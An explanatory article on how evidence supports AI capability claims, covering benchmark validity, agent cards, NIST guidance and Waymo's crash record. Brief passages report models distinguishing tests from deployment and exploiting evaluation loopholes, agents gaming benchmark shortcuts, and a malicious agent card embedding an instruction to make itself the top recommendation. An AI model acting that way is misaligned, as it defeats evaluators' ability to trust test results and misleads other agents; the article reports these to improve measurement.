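# Evidence for AI capability claims, before and after deployment

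## What a capability claim says

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can do a specified task, at a specified success rate, under specified conditions. Laboratories make such claims when they release a model, and companies make them when they sell a product built on one. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to do tasks with some independence, now publish them to one another. Anyone who relies on a claim needs evidence that it is true, that it stays true once the system is in use, and that it still holds after another company's system takes over the job.

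Most of that evidence comes from benchmarks and records. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare systems. A record is stored evidence of what a system did or how it was tested, such as a log, an incident report or a file of test results.

Suppose a wholesaler receives 10,000 invoices a month. An AI agent copies ten values from each one into the accounts, including the supplier's name, the date, the total and the bank account. The agent's seller advertises it as "95% accurate".

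The 95% figure is ambiguous unless the claim states what was counted. If it counts single values, the agent gets 5,000 of the month's 100,000 values wrong, and the number of invoices with mistakes depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, about 60% of invoices have no mistakes (0.95^10, for ten values per invoice). If they are concentrated on a few bad scans, the share could be as high as 95%. If every error is on a different invoice, it is 50%.

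Published tests have scored extraction both by single values and by whole documents. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) scored an existing tool, LlamaExtractor, by single values and found 94% correct overall and 91% correct on line items, the rows that list what the customer bought. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) scored whole documents, and the best system extracted 61% of them perfectly. The researchers made their 100 documents hard on purpose and do not present them as ordinary office work.

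Suppose the wholesaler asks, and the seller settles on the stricter reading, that the agent gets all ten values right on 95 out of 100 invoices without human help. That is close to a proper capability claim, but it still lacks its conditions, namely which invoices and which version of the agent.

### Five claims that pass for one

A buyer may read "95% accurate" as any of five different claims, and evidence for one is often useless for another.

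The weakest claim is that the agent can read an invoice at all. One success proves it, provided somebody checked the result and the agent really did the reading. Failures are poor evidence against it, because clearer instructions or a cleaner scan might have led to success. A live demonstration at a sales meeting is therefore good evidence, but only for this claim.

The claim that the agent succeeds 95% of the time is about a rate, so a single invoice is only weak evidence for or against it. Testing the claim requires a batch of invoices with known answers, a rule for what counts as correct, a count that includes the failures, and an account of where the invoices came from. Even then, the measured rate will have some error because it depends on which invoices happened to be sampled.

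Two systems that are both 95% accurate can also fail in different ways. One agent might misread a random 5% of invoices, while another misreads every invoice from certain suppliers, who send 5% of the total. A second reading would catch many of the first agent's mistakes but none of the other's. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, put each document through a model five times and found that agreement among the answers was a weak sign of correctness. Many of the errors were systematic, with the model returning the same wrong value every time. Average accuracy therefore doesn't measure reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small variations of a task.

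A claim that one system beats another requires testing both on the same documents under the same scoring rule. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested 14 methods on 370 business documents. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, a specialised extraction service, scored 95.6% at 8.1 cents a page, while the coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% at 27.8 cents a page. These results support ranking LlamaExtract Agentic Plus above Codex on those documents. A ranking can hold even if the percentages are misleading, for instance because the test documents were easier for both systems than the buyer's documents. But the better system may still be too inaccurate to use.

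Another kind of claim is that the agent never fails in some stated way, for example that it never submits a wrong bank account number for payment. No number of successes can prove such a claim, though one failure refutes it. Average accuracy is hardly relevant here because, as Jin and colleagues point out, a single misread account number or transposed amount that goes through without review is a critical error in a bank. Their method estimates the probability that each extracted value is correct, approves values above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. With errors limited to 10% of approved values, it could automatically approve 49% to 72% of all values, compared with 0.1% to 7% using the models' stated confidence. This is a large improvement, but it still only limits the error rate. Support for "never" would have to come from the system's design, such as a separate rule that blocks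 payment to any account missing from the supplier list, and evaluators would then need to inspect that rule.

The fifth claim is that the agent will continue to perform. Tests and logs cover only the past, so this claim always rests partly on the assumption that next month's invoices and software will resemble those in the evidence. New tests at intervals can detect when that assumption fails, which a single test of any size cannot do.

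### How claims reach the people who rely on them

Launch announcements tend to describe AI models in broad terms. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" for GPT-4 on graduate exams and Anthropic's claim of graduate-level reasoning for Claude. The tests behind such claims are often narrow, such as multiple-choice science questions. The brief suggests that policymakers ask what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. It also distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which cannot. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion, and a high score on it supports the claim that a model will work as a calculator. The same score is weak evidence of intelligence, which is a construct.

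Sales claims often include a number, but a number alone does not make a claim sound. Hypatos' *Invoice Processing AI Agent*, a product page, advertises 99.95% accuracy on single fields, a figure that means little until the buyer knows which invoices it describes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, challenged another seller's figure. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate and, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), claimed this accuracy for all types of text. Independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. The FTC alleged that the tool's underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Under the agency's final order, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the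 time it makes the claim.

An AI agent can make capability claims to other agents in a small file called an "agent card". The card is part of the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google released in April 2025 so that an agent at one company could hand a task to an agent at another. A year later, more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An agent's owner can publish its card at a fixed web address. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, part of the protocol's documentation, likens the card to a business card and describes it as the agent's own account of itself. An agent with a task to hand out reads these cards to choose which agent to give it to. It has little other information, because the protocol does not expose the other agents' models, tools or memory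 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

The invoice agent's card would list a skill, perhaps "read invoice", with a free-text description and a few sample requests. The seller could type "95% accurate" into the description. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the fourteen fields of a card in version 1.0 of the protocol, and none of them is for test results. The "capabilities" field covers communication features, such as whether the agent can stream its output. The protocol requires an agent whose card does not offer push notifications to answer a request for them with a specific error, but it has no comparable check on whether an agent can perform the skills its card lists. Ghumare calls the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation".

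The owner of an agent may also sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature proves who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress. They searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid public cards. Two people read every card and classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein. Its description claimed "94.7% accuracy" and included an instruction that Einstein should be the top recommendation. Even the 282 benign cards were judged only on their text, because the two readers did not run the agents to see whether they could do the work.

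Several engineers have proposed fixes. *TessIndex* (2026) would attach tamper-resistant receipts to claims that have been checked. *Pramana* (2026) would have agents grade the grounds for a claim, treating an agent's word about itself as weak and a third party's test as strong. Either scheme would show a buyer that a check took place, but a receipt cannot show whether the check was any good.

### From the score to next month's invoices

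Even if the seller's 95% figure for the invoice agent comes from a test, the wholesaler still has four steps to take before relying on it, and each step needs its own evidence.

Inferring an ability from a test score depends on construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure. The inference is fairly small for reading invoices, because the test and the job are nearly the same activity, but large for "reasoning". Even a model that reads invoices, though, might owe part of its score to test invoices that were in its training data.

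An agent's ability is weaker evidence of how it will perform on a buyer's own cases than it may seem. Hypatos itself warns that a vendor with 99% accuracy on clean digital invoices from large suppliers may reach 85% on scans from small ones, and that a company with both kinds needs a figure weighted by its real volumes. If the invoice agent had those two accuracy rates and five in every seven test invoices were clean, its overall score would be exactly 95%. A wholesaler who receives clean invoices and scans in equal numbers would get 92%, which means 800 faulty invoices a month instead of the expected 500.

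The same arithmetic applies when the mix of invoices changes over time. Suppose the wholesaler does start with five clean invoices in seven, then takes on many small suppliers who send scans, until scans make up half of the invoices. Accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, although the software has not changed. This is distribution shift, a change in the mix or nature of the cases a system receives, compared with those in its test. The drop in accuracy is called degradation, which means any drop in a deployed system's performance, whatever the cause. A bad software update can produce the same three-point drop, so the wholesaler cannot tell from the drop alone whether the invoices or the agent caused it.

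The wholesaler may also change provider, the organisation that supplies the model or agent or runs someone else's model as a service. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) separates a capability, which is a stable description of what a system can do, from the replaceable implementation behind it, whose health can change while the description stays the same. *Capability Internet* (Wen, Li and Wu, 2026) proposes attaching dated observations of quality and references to evidence to each live implementation. It also gives a formal condition for replacing one implementation with another. The new one must accept every input that the old description allowed, and its results must meet every condition that the old description set. A replacement that reads PDF files but not photographs fails the input requirement if the old description covered both. The 95% is harder to carry over,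 because the old provider's test results do not apply to a new provider that copies its skill description word for word.

People disagree about what kind of evidence can justify a buyer in taking these steps. Some put controlled tests first, because only a trial on cases with known answers, under conditions the tester sets, separates what the system can do from everything else that affects the result. Others trust the operating record, because long use in real work reveals cases and failures that no tester thought of. Still others would limit the claim to one stated use and let it expire unless someone renews the evidence.

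## The case for controlled tests

Advocates of well-built controlled tests include academics who study benchmarks and staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates leading models. Few of them would say that a test settles everything. They complain, as Keller, Steed and Bergman do in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, that many evaluators do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether they measured it well, and they think the solution is better measurement.

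Testing the invoice agent has advantages that live use rarely offers. In live use, the wholesaler learns of a mistake only if somebody notices it, and a wrong invoice date may go unnoticed forever. In a test, people have already read every invoice and written down the ten correct values, so the tester can count every mistake. Two agents can also process the same invoices under the same rules, so a difference in their scores can't come from one having easier invoices. The tester can run one invoice five times to see if the answer changes, or include 200 handwritten invoices even if only two arrive in a normal month. No payments go out during a test, so a wrong bank account number loses no money.

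NIST (2026) launched a programme along these lines in July, called the AI Technology Evaluation. A data provider submits a task and an original dataset that nobody else can see, and NIST runs the submitted models on it with the same metrics and scoring. Keeping the data secret guards against contamination, where a model's training data contains test questions or answers. NIST acts as a neutral third party and plans to publish each model's scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model, so it has produced little evidence so far. According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed to support AI evaluation during federal procurement, when a test can still stop a bad purchase.

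### How to build a valid test

Known answers and equal conditions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Psychologists met this problem first because they can't observe personality traits directly and have to infer them from answers to questions. Their work on construct validity now guides much of the criticism of AI benchmarks.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well the builders of language-model benchmarks ensure that their tests measure what they claim to measure. A keyword search of 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0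 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

Building a test starts with defining the ability. "Reads invoices" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether handwritten invoices count, or invoices in foreign currencies, or invoices with two different totals. If the ability has parts, such as reading a blurred figure and identifying the total, the tester should score them separately. In the review, 78.2% of articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning.

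The tester then needs tasks that require this ability and as little else as possible. An agent might read every invoice correctly and still fail because it saved the values in a badly formed file. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output at least some of the time. They recommend testing that skill on its own, or allowing retries, so that formatting errors don't distort the score. They also found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only constructed ones, such as questions about invented conversations.

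Any set of test invoices is a sample from all the invoices the tester could have used. The wholesaler could draw at random from last year's files, or draw a fixed number from each type of supplier. Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is to hand, is easier. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers. Reusing old tests brings similar problems and raises the risk of contamination, so the reviewers recommend keeping some items unpublished.

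Scoring is simple when there is one right answer, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some items. Comparing scores takes more care, but only 16.0% of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a lead of one percentage point is real or due to chance.

The last step is to check the score against other measures. If a test measures document reading, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of document reading (convergent validity), and its scores should correlate less with scores on unrelated tests, such as history quizzes (discriminant validity). The tester can also read through the failures. If most are formatting mistakes, the test needs fixing. Of the articles, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of its kind, 32.4% compared models with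 people, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting.

Bean and colleagues turned these findings into an eight-part checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Build a representative dataset.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

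The reviewers tried it out on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its creators had defined the task clearly and written new questions. They had also recognised that arithmetic slips might obscure reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. But they kept no questions secret, and models later did much worse on fresh questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. The reviewers still judged GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they were more doubtful that its scores measured logical reasoning.

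Nearly every article in the review had a weakness somewhere, but this is a weak argument against tests because a builder can fix most of these faults before running anything. A more serious gap is that the review surveyed practice without examining whether benchmarks that follow the checklist predict real performance better than benchmarks that ignore it. It also left out tests that laboratories publish outside the conferences, which launch announcements often rely on.

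### Task validity and outcome validity

Agents are harder to test than models that answer questions. An agent uses tools in an environment and may produce a program or an altered database, which have no simple answer key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a rigorous test of agents.

They call the first one task validity, which means that an agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question. A task is invalid if it allows a shortcut. For example, if the file name of a scan includes the invoice total, an agent can report the total without reading the page. A task is also invalid if it is impossible, as when the page with the bank account number is missing and even an agent that reads perfectly would fail.

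Outcome validity concerns the check at the end. The check should report success if and only if the agent really succeeded. Software that accepts any answer containing the correct total will pass an agent that lists every number on the page. Software that wants "1250" and rejects "1,250.00" will fail an agent that was right. When both conditions hold, they form a chain:

ability ⇔ success at the task ⇔ a pass from the checker

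A pass is then practically proof of the ability. This inference works best for an ability an agent either has or lacks, because an agent that is right 95% of the time will sometimes fail at a task it can do.

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a checklist after studying 17 popular agent benchmarks and published reports of faults. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a plain-language account of the work, says the checklist has 43 items. For task validity, testers should clear out leftover data between tasks, keep the agent away from the answers, and freeze the environment so that changes to outside websites can't affect the test. They can use an automatic solver to show that a task is possible. A pilot run can also reveal problems. If agents keep failing at easy tasks, one of those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only at the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.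 For outcome validity, testers should measure how much of a program their checks run, look for unwanted changes to a database as well as the intended one, and compare any AI judge with human judges.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. They also used the checklist while developing CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. This result supports the checklist better than the list of flaws does, because it shows that a test became more accurate when its builders followed the advice.

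Other researchers have since adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a test in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results in science. A pilot study exposed shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. They now keep the final test data from the agent and have a separate agent compute the score, so the first agent never grades itself with its own code. Another agent, which they validated against human judgement, checks each run for attempts to game the evaluation. They say the main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

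### Estimating an ability from many benchmarks

Even a careful benchmark has quirks, such as odd phrasing or a few wrong answers in the key. One way round them is to treat many benchmarks as noisy measurements of a smaller number of hidden abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the standard model for this, which psychologists use on intelligence tests and personality surveys:

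x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores on all the benchmarks, and f is the shorter list of its hidden abilities. L is a table of weights, called loadings, for how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is the error specific to each benchmark. In an invented example with two abilities, reading and arithmetic, an invoice test might have loadings of 0.8 on reading and 0.1 on arithmetic, a receipt test 0.7 and 0.2, and a tax puzzle 0.1 and 0.9. The analyst sees only the scores, and software estimates the loadings and abilities from how the scores rise and fall together across many AI models. The invoice and receipt tests both load heavily on reading, which shows convergent validity, and the tax puzzle's low loading on reading shows discriminant validity.

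There is a complication with AI models, which is that larger ones do better at almost everything. A "general ability" that emerges from the scores may be little more than size. Kearns therefore let each ability depend on n, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model):

f = w log(n) + ε

The weight w determines how fast an ability grows with size, and ε covers whatever size doesn't explain. Kearns also assumed that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, from guessing level to 100%, so going from 95% to 99% requires a bigger gain in ability than going from 70% to 74%.

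The data covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on topics from sarcasm to logical deduction. In the standard statistical model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzle sets had in common, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns's version had three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first had most to do with counting and simple parsing, the second with reasoning steps and the intuition that detects sarcasm, and the third with keeping track of things over several steps. Kearns concludes that the general ability reported in earlier work is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

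The results support that conclusion less well than they seem to. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without model size, and it produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve seems to have split up the dominant factor, with little contribution from the size term. Including size did improve two standard measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity.

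It is more useful for a buyer to know whether estimated abilities predict performance on a task that the estimate left out. Kearns held back each puzzle set in turn and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the rest. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. But the advantage over the rival was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The puzzles were also all multiple-choice and rather contrived, so the study can't show that the method would work for invoices.

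Statistical models can also get more information out of a single benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. A group of the AI models averaged about 83% both on puzzles about small tables and on puzzles about logical fallacies, but they were more consistent from one try to the next on a given table question than on a given fallacy question. The estimates also helped to check the test questions. On a set of hard science questions, difficulty for the AI models had little to do with the question writers' difficulty labels, which may mean that different things are hard for people and for AI models, or that the labels are wrong.

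### What NIST and its partners recommend

In January 2026 NIST published voluntary draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which software scores without a person judging each answer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the guidelines into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft's advice includes debugging the test, quantifying uncertainty, sharing details and data, and qualifying any claims based on the results.

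*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft with more detailed advice for outside evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. Evaluators often adjust a model's instructions to get the best out of it. Doing this on the same questions they use for the final score inflates the score, and the network describes this mistake as among the most common and consequential. It recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. With 100 invoices, a tester might use two to five for first experiments, about 70 for adjusting the instructions and the remaining 25 or so for the final score, without looking at those until the adjusting is over.

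The network also says that evaluators should always score outputs in the same way but need not give every model identical instructions, because wording that suits one model may hide what another can do. If the wholesaler wants to know which agent could be best after some work, it should give each one instructions that suit it. If it plans to use one fixed set of instructions, it should test with those.

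Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the NIST draft gives too little attention to reliability. It reports on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with rephrased instructions and deliberate faults such as timeouts. Their criticism of current testing methods strengthens the case for controlled tests, because only a tester who controls the conditions can repeat a task exactly or change one thing at a time.

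The advocates acknowledge that automated benchmarks have limits. NIST accepts that they cannot meet every objective, and the International Network warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score. A buyer's own work may also look nothing like a public benchmark. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that a further NIST draft, from August 2026, addresses this problem with a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations. Using this method, the wholesaler would test agents on its own invoices.

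It is less clear how well even a good test predicts what happens after deployment. Keller and colleagues list this among their field's open questions.

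## The case for the operating record

Traffic-safety researchers, insurers and economists who study work often trust a system's operating record after deployment more than any test. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, call actual on-road performance the "gold standard" for assessing the safety of a vehicle technology. All five authors work for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

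A test contains only the cases that somebody thought to include, but the wholesaler's suppliers will also send documents that nobody expected, such as a credit note laid out like an invoice or an invoice with the total corrected in pen. Over a year the agent will meet many of these at the rate they really occur, so nobody has to guess the right mix of clean invoices and scans. The record also reflects how people use the agent. If clerks come to trust it and stop checking its output, more errors will get through, which a test of the agent alone can't show. The wholesaler may never notice a wrong date, but people tend to notice the most harmful errors, because a supplier who hasn't been paid will call.

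The behaviour of recent AI models adds to the case for the operating record. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Ordinary office work is full of such workflows, so a high score on hard questions is a poor guide to practical usefulness. According to the report, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a carefully built test will mislead, a problem that records of real use largely avoid.

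### Driverless cars and human drivers

A count of failures proves little without a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for an event to occur, such as miles driven or invoices handled. A company that reports 100 crashes may have safe cars or dangerous ones, depending on how far they drove. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that adjust for exposure above regulators' event counts and incident reports as evidence for comparisons.

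The best-known studies of this kind concern Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) compares the crash rates of Waymo's cars with those of human drivers. It covers 7.14 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver up to October 2023, nearly all in Phoenix and San Francisco.

The crash reports came from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which requires companies to report their driverless cars' crashes. The researchers couldn't compare these directly with police records of human crashes. Companies had to report any property damage, while people don't report 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Human drivers also use motorways, while Waymo's service then used only roads with limits of up to 50 mph.

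Kusano and colleagues dealt with these differences one at a time. They used human crash rates only for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, and raised the injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. The resulting human rates were 1.81 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 5.82 in San Francisco. They then weighted the cities by Waymo's mileage, about three quarters of which was in Phoenix, to get a combined human rate of 2.80.

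At that rate, human drivers would have had 20 injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars had four, which is 80% fewer. With so few crashes the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 96% fewer. One more crash would have changed the result by five percentage points. Waymo (2023) first announced a reduction of 85%, before the researchers revised the paper. For crashes reported to the police, Waymo's rate was 2.1 per million miles and the human rate was 4.68, a reduction of 55%. Even without any allowance for unreported human crashes, Waymo had 71% fewer injury crashes.

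The results for crashes with any damage were inconclusive. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 57% above one estimate of the human rate and 70% below another, which came from ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment. About half of Waymo's crashes changed the speed of the vehicles by less than 1 mph, and nobody knows how many crashes that minor human drivers have.

Comparing mismatched crash rates can reverse the result. Waymo had 16.5 crashes of any kind per million miles in San Francisco, while human drivers across the United States had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Dividing the first rate by the second makes Waymo look four times as dangerous. According to Kusano and colleagues, a 2024 study by Cummings made this mistake.

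### What the RAVE checklist requires

Experts from universities, insurers and vehicle companies met in Washington in January 2024 to agree on how to make such comparisons. The resulting Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist makes 15 recommendations on the quality, transparency and interpretation of studies (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, *RAVE Checklist*, 2024).

The checklist begins with matching the human and driverless data on both crashes and exposure, including the unit of counting. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. If a driverless car also travels 100 miles and then hits somebody, it has crashed as often as each of those drivers. An analyst who compares its one crash per 100 miles with the human figure of one per 200 will conclude that it is twice as dangerous. This mistake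 is large in US data, where the rate per vehicle is about 1.8 times the rate per crash.

Some bias will remain after matching, so researchers should show how the results change under different assumptions, or choose the assumption that makes the driverless car look worse. Kusano and colleagues did the latter when they counted a crash as police-reported even if the company had answered "unknown" to the question about a police investigation.

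The checklist favours directly measurable outcomes, such as whether an airbag opened. Even these can be misleading. For example, counting towed vehicles would be unfair to driverless cars, because a minor knock can damage a sensor and leave the car unable to drive itself. Studies should also report statistical uncertainty.

To be transparent, researchers should name their data sources and describe both groups of vehicles. They should state which company's system they studied, where and when it drove, and whether a person supervised it. They should list the study's limitations and document every step well enough that someone with the same data could repeat the analysis.

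The rest of the checklist covers what people may conclude. A good record on minor crashes doesn't establish a good record on severe ones, which often have different causes. Results should also be given as crashes per mile, because miles per crash can hide large differences. Going from 750,000 to 1,000,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25%, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 adds the same number of miles but cuts the rate by 50%.

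The same rules would apply to the invoice agent. Suppose its log shows 500 faulty invoices in a month, while the clerks who did the job before corrected only 300. If people noticed only half of the clerks' mistakes, the clerks were really getting 600 invoices wrong, 100 more than the agent's log shows.

The checklist is voluntary, but work on an international standard now draws on it. Its authors include employees of Waymo and Cruise, another driverless taxi company, so the industry helped write the rules for judging itself. Where the data are uncertain, though, those rules tend to work against the industry.

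### The record after 271 million miles

Waymo's newest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 38 times as many as in the first study. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that this was the first time Waymo had expressed its results as a number of crashes avoided. Waymo gives these rates:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
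|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer crashes) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer) |

The reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as in the first study, but it is now based on about 180 crashes instead of four. The human rate is higher than before, partly because Waymo now adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The larger record also shows that the reduction varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The reduction was much smaller for crashes in which the front of one vehicle hits the rear of another: human drivers would have had 169, and Waymo had 88.

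The human rate includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is a modest standard. Waymo cites a stricter comparison of insurance claims, made with the insurer Swiss Re. It found that over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The newest crash figures are also limited because they exclude motorways, do not adjust for time of day, and cover too few miles to judge deaths separately.

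Waymo produced or helped produce all of these results, so a separate count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, is especially useful. Its researchers took the crash reports that all driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police, and only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

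Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The count wasn't wholly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and because the lead researcher, Eric Teoh, had helped write the RAVE checklist. Still, a different team that sorted the crashes by its own rule also found a large reduction.

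### More code, but not much more software

Records of outcomes can also show that an impressive result earlier in the process matters less than it seems. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They combined public activity with data on each developer's use of AI tools, and used a matched event study, which compares people before and after a change with similar people who haven't made it.

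The researchers counted commits, or saved changes to a program. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But as MIT Sloan reports, developers with these tools started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the versions of a program that go to users.

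Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Finished software also needs work that people still do, and faster coding doesn't speed up that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. An elasticity this low implies that a lot more AI effort adds little unless people do more too.

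One release may contain far more than another, so releases are an imperfect measure of output. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't. Usage may still catch up, since new software takes time to gain users.

A controlled test of coding speed would have missed all of this, but so would a badly chosen operating record. Commits come from developers' actual work, but a company that tracked only commits would have concluded that its output had nearly tripled. The wholesaler could make the same mistake by counting how many invoices the agent reads per hour. If clerks still have to approve every payment, suppliers may be paid no sooner than before.

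### Who goes first, and who holds the data

Advocates of the operating record concede that a system has no such record until it is deployed. Kusano and colleagues state that studies like theirs can't establish that a system is safe before deployment. At that stage a company has only predictions from tests. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its system. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

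Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions about any one version. The record is therefore better evidence about the service over several years than about its latest software. For new versions, Waymo relies on tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release.

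The other concession is that the operator usually owns the data. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, a third driverless taxi company, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company. But a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

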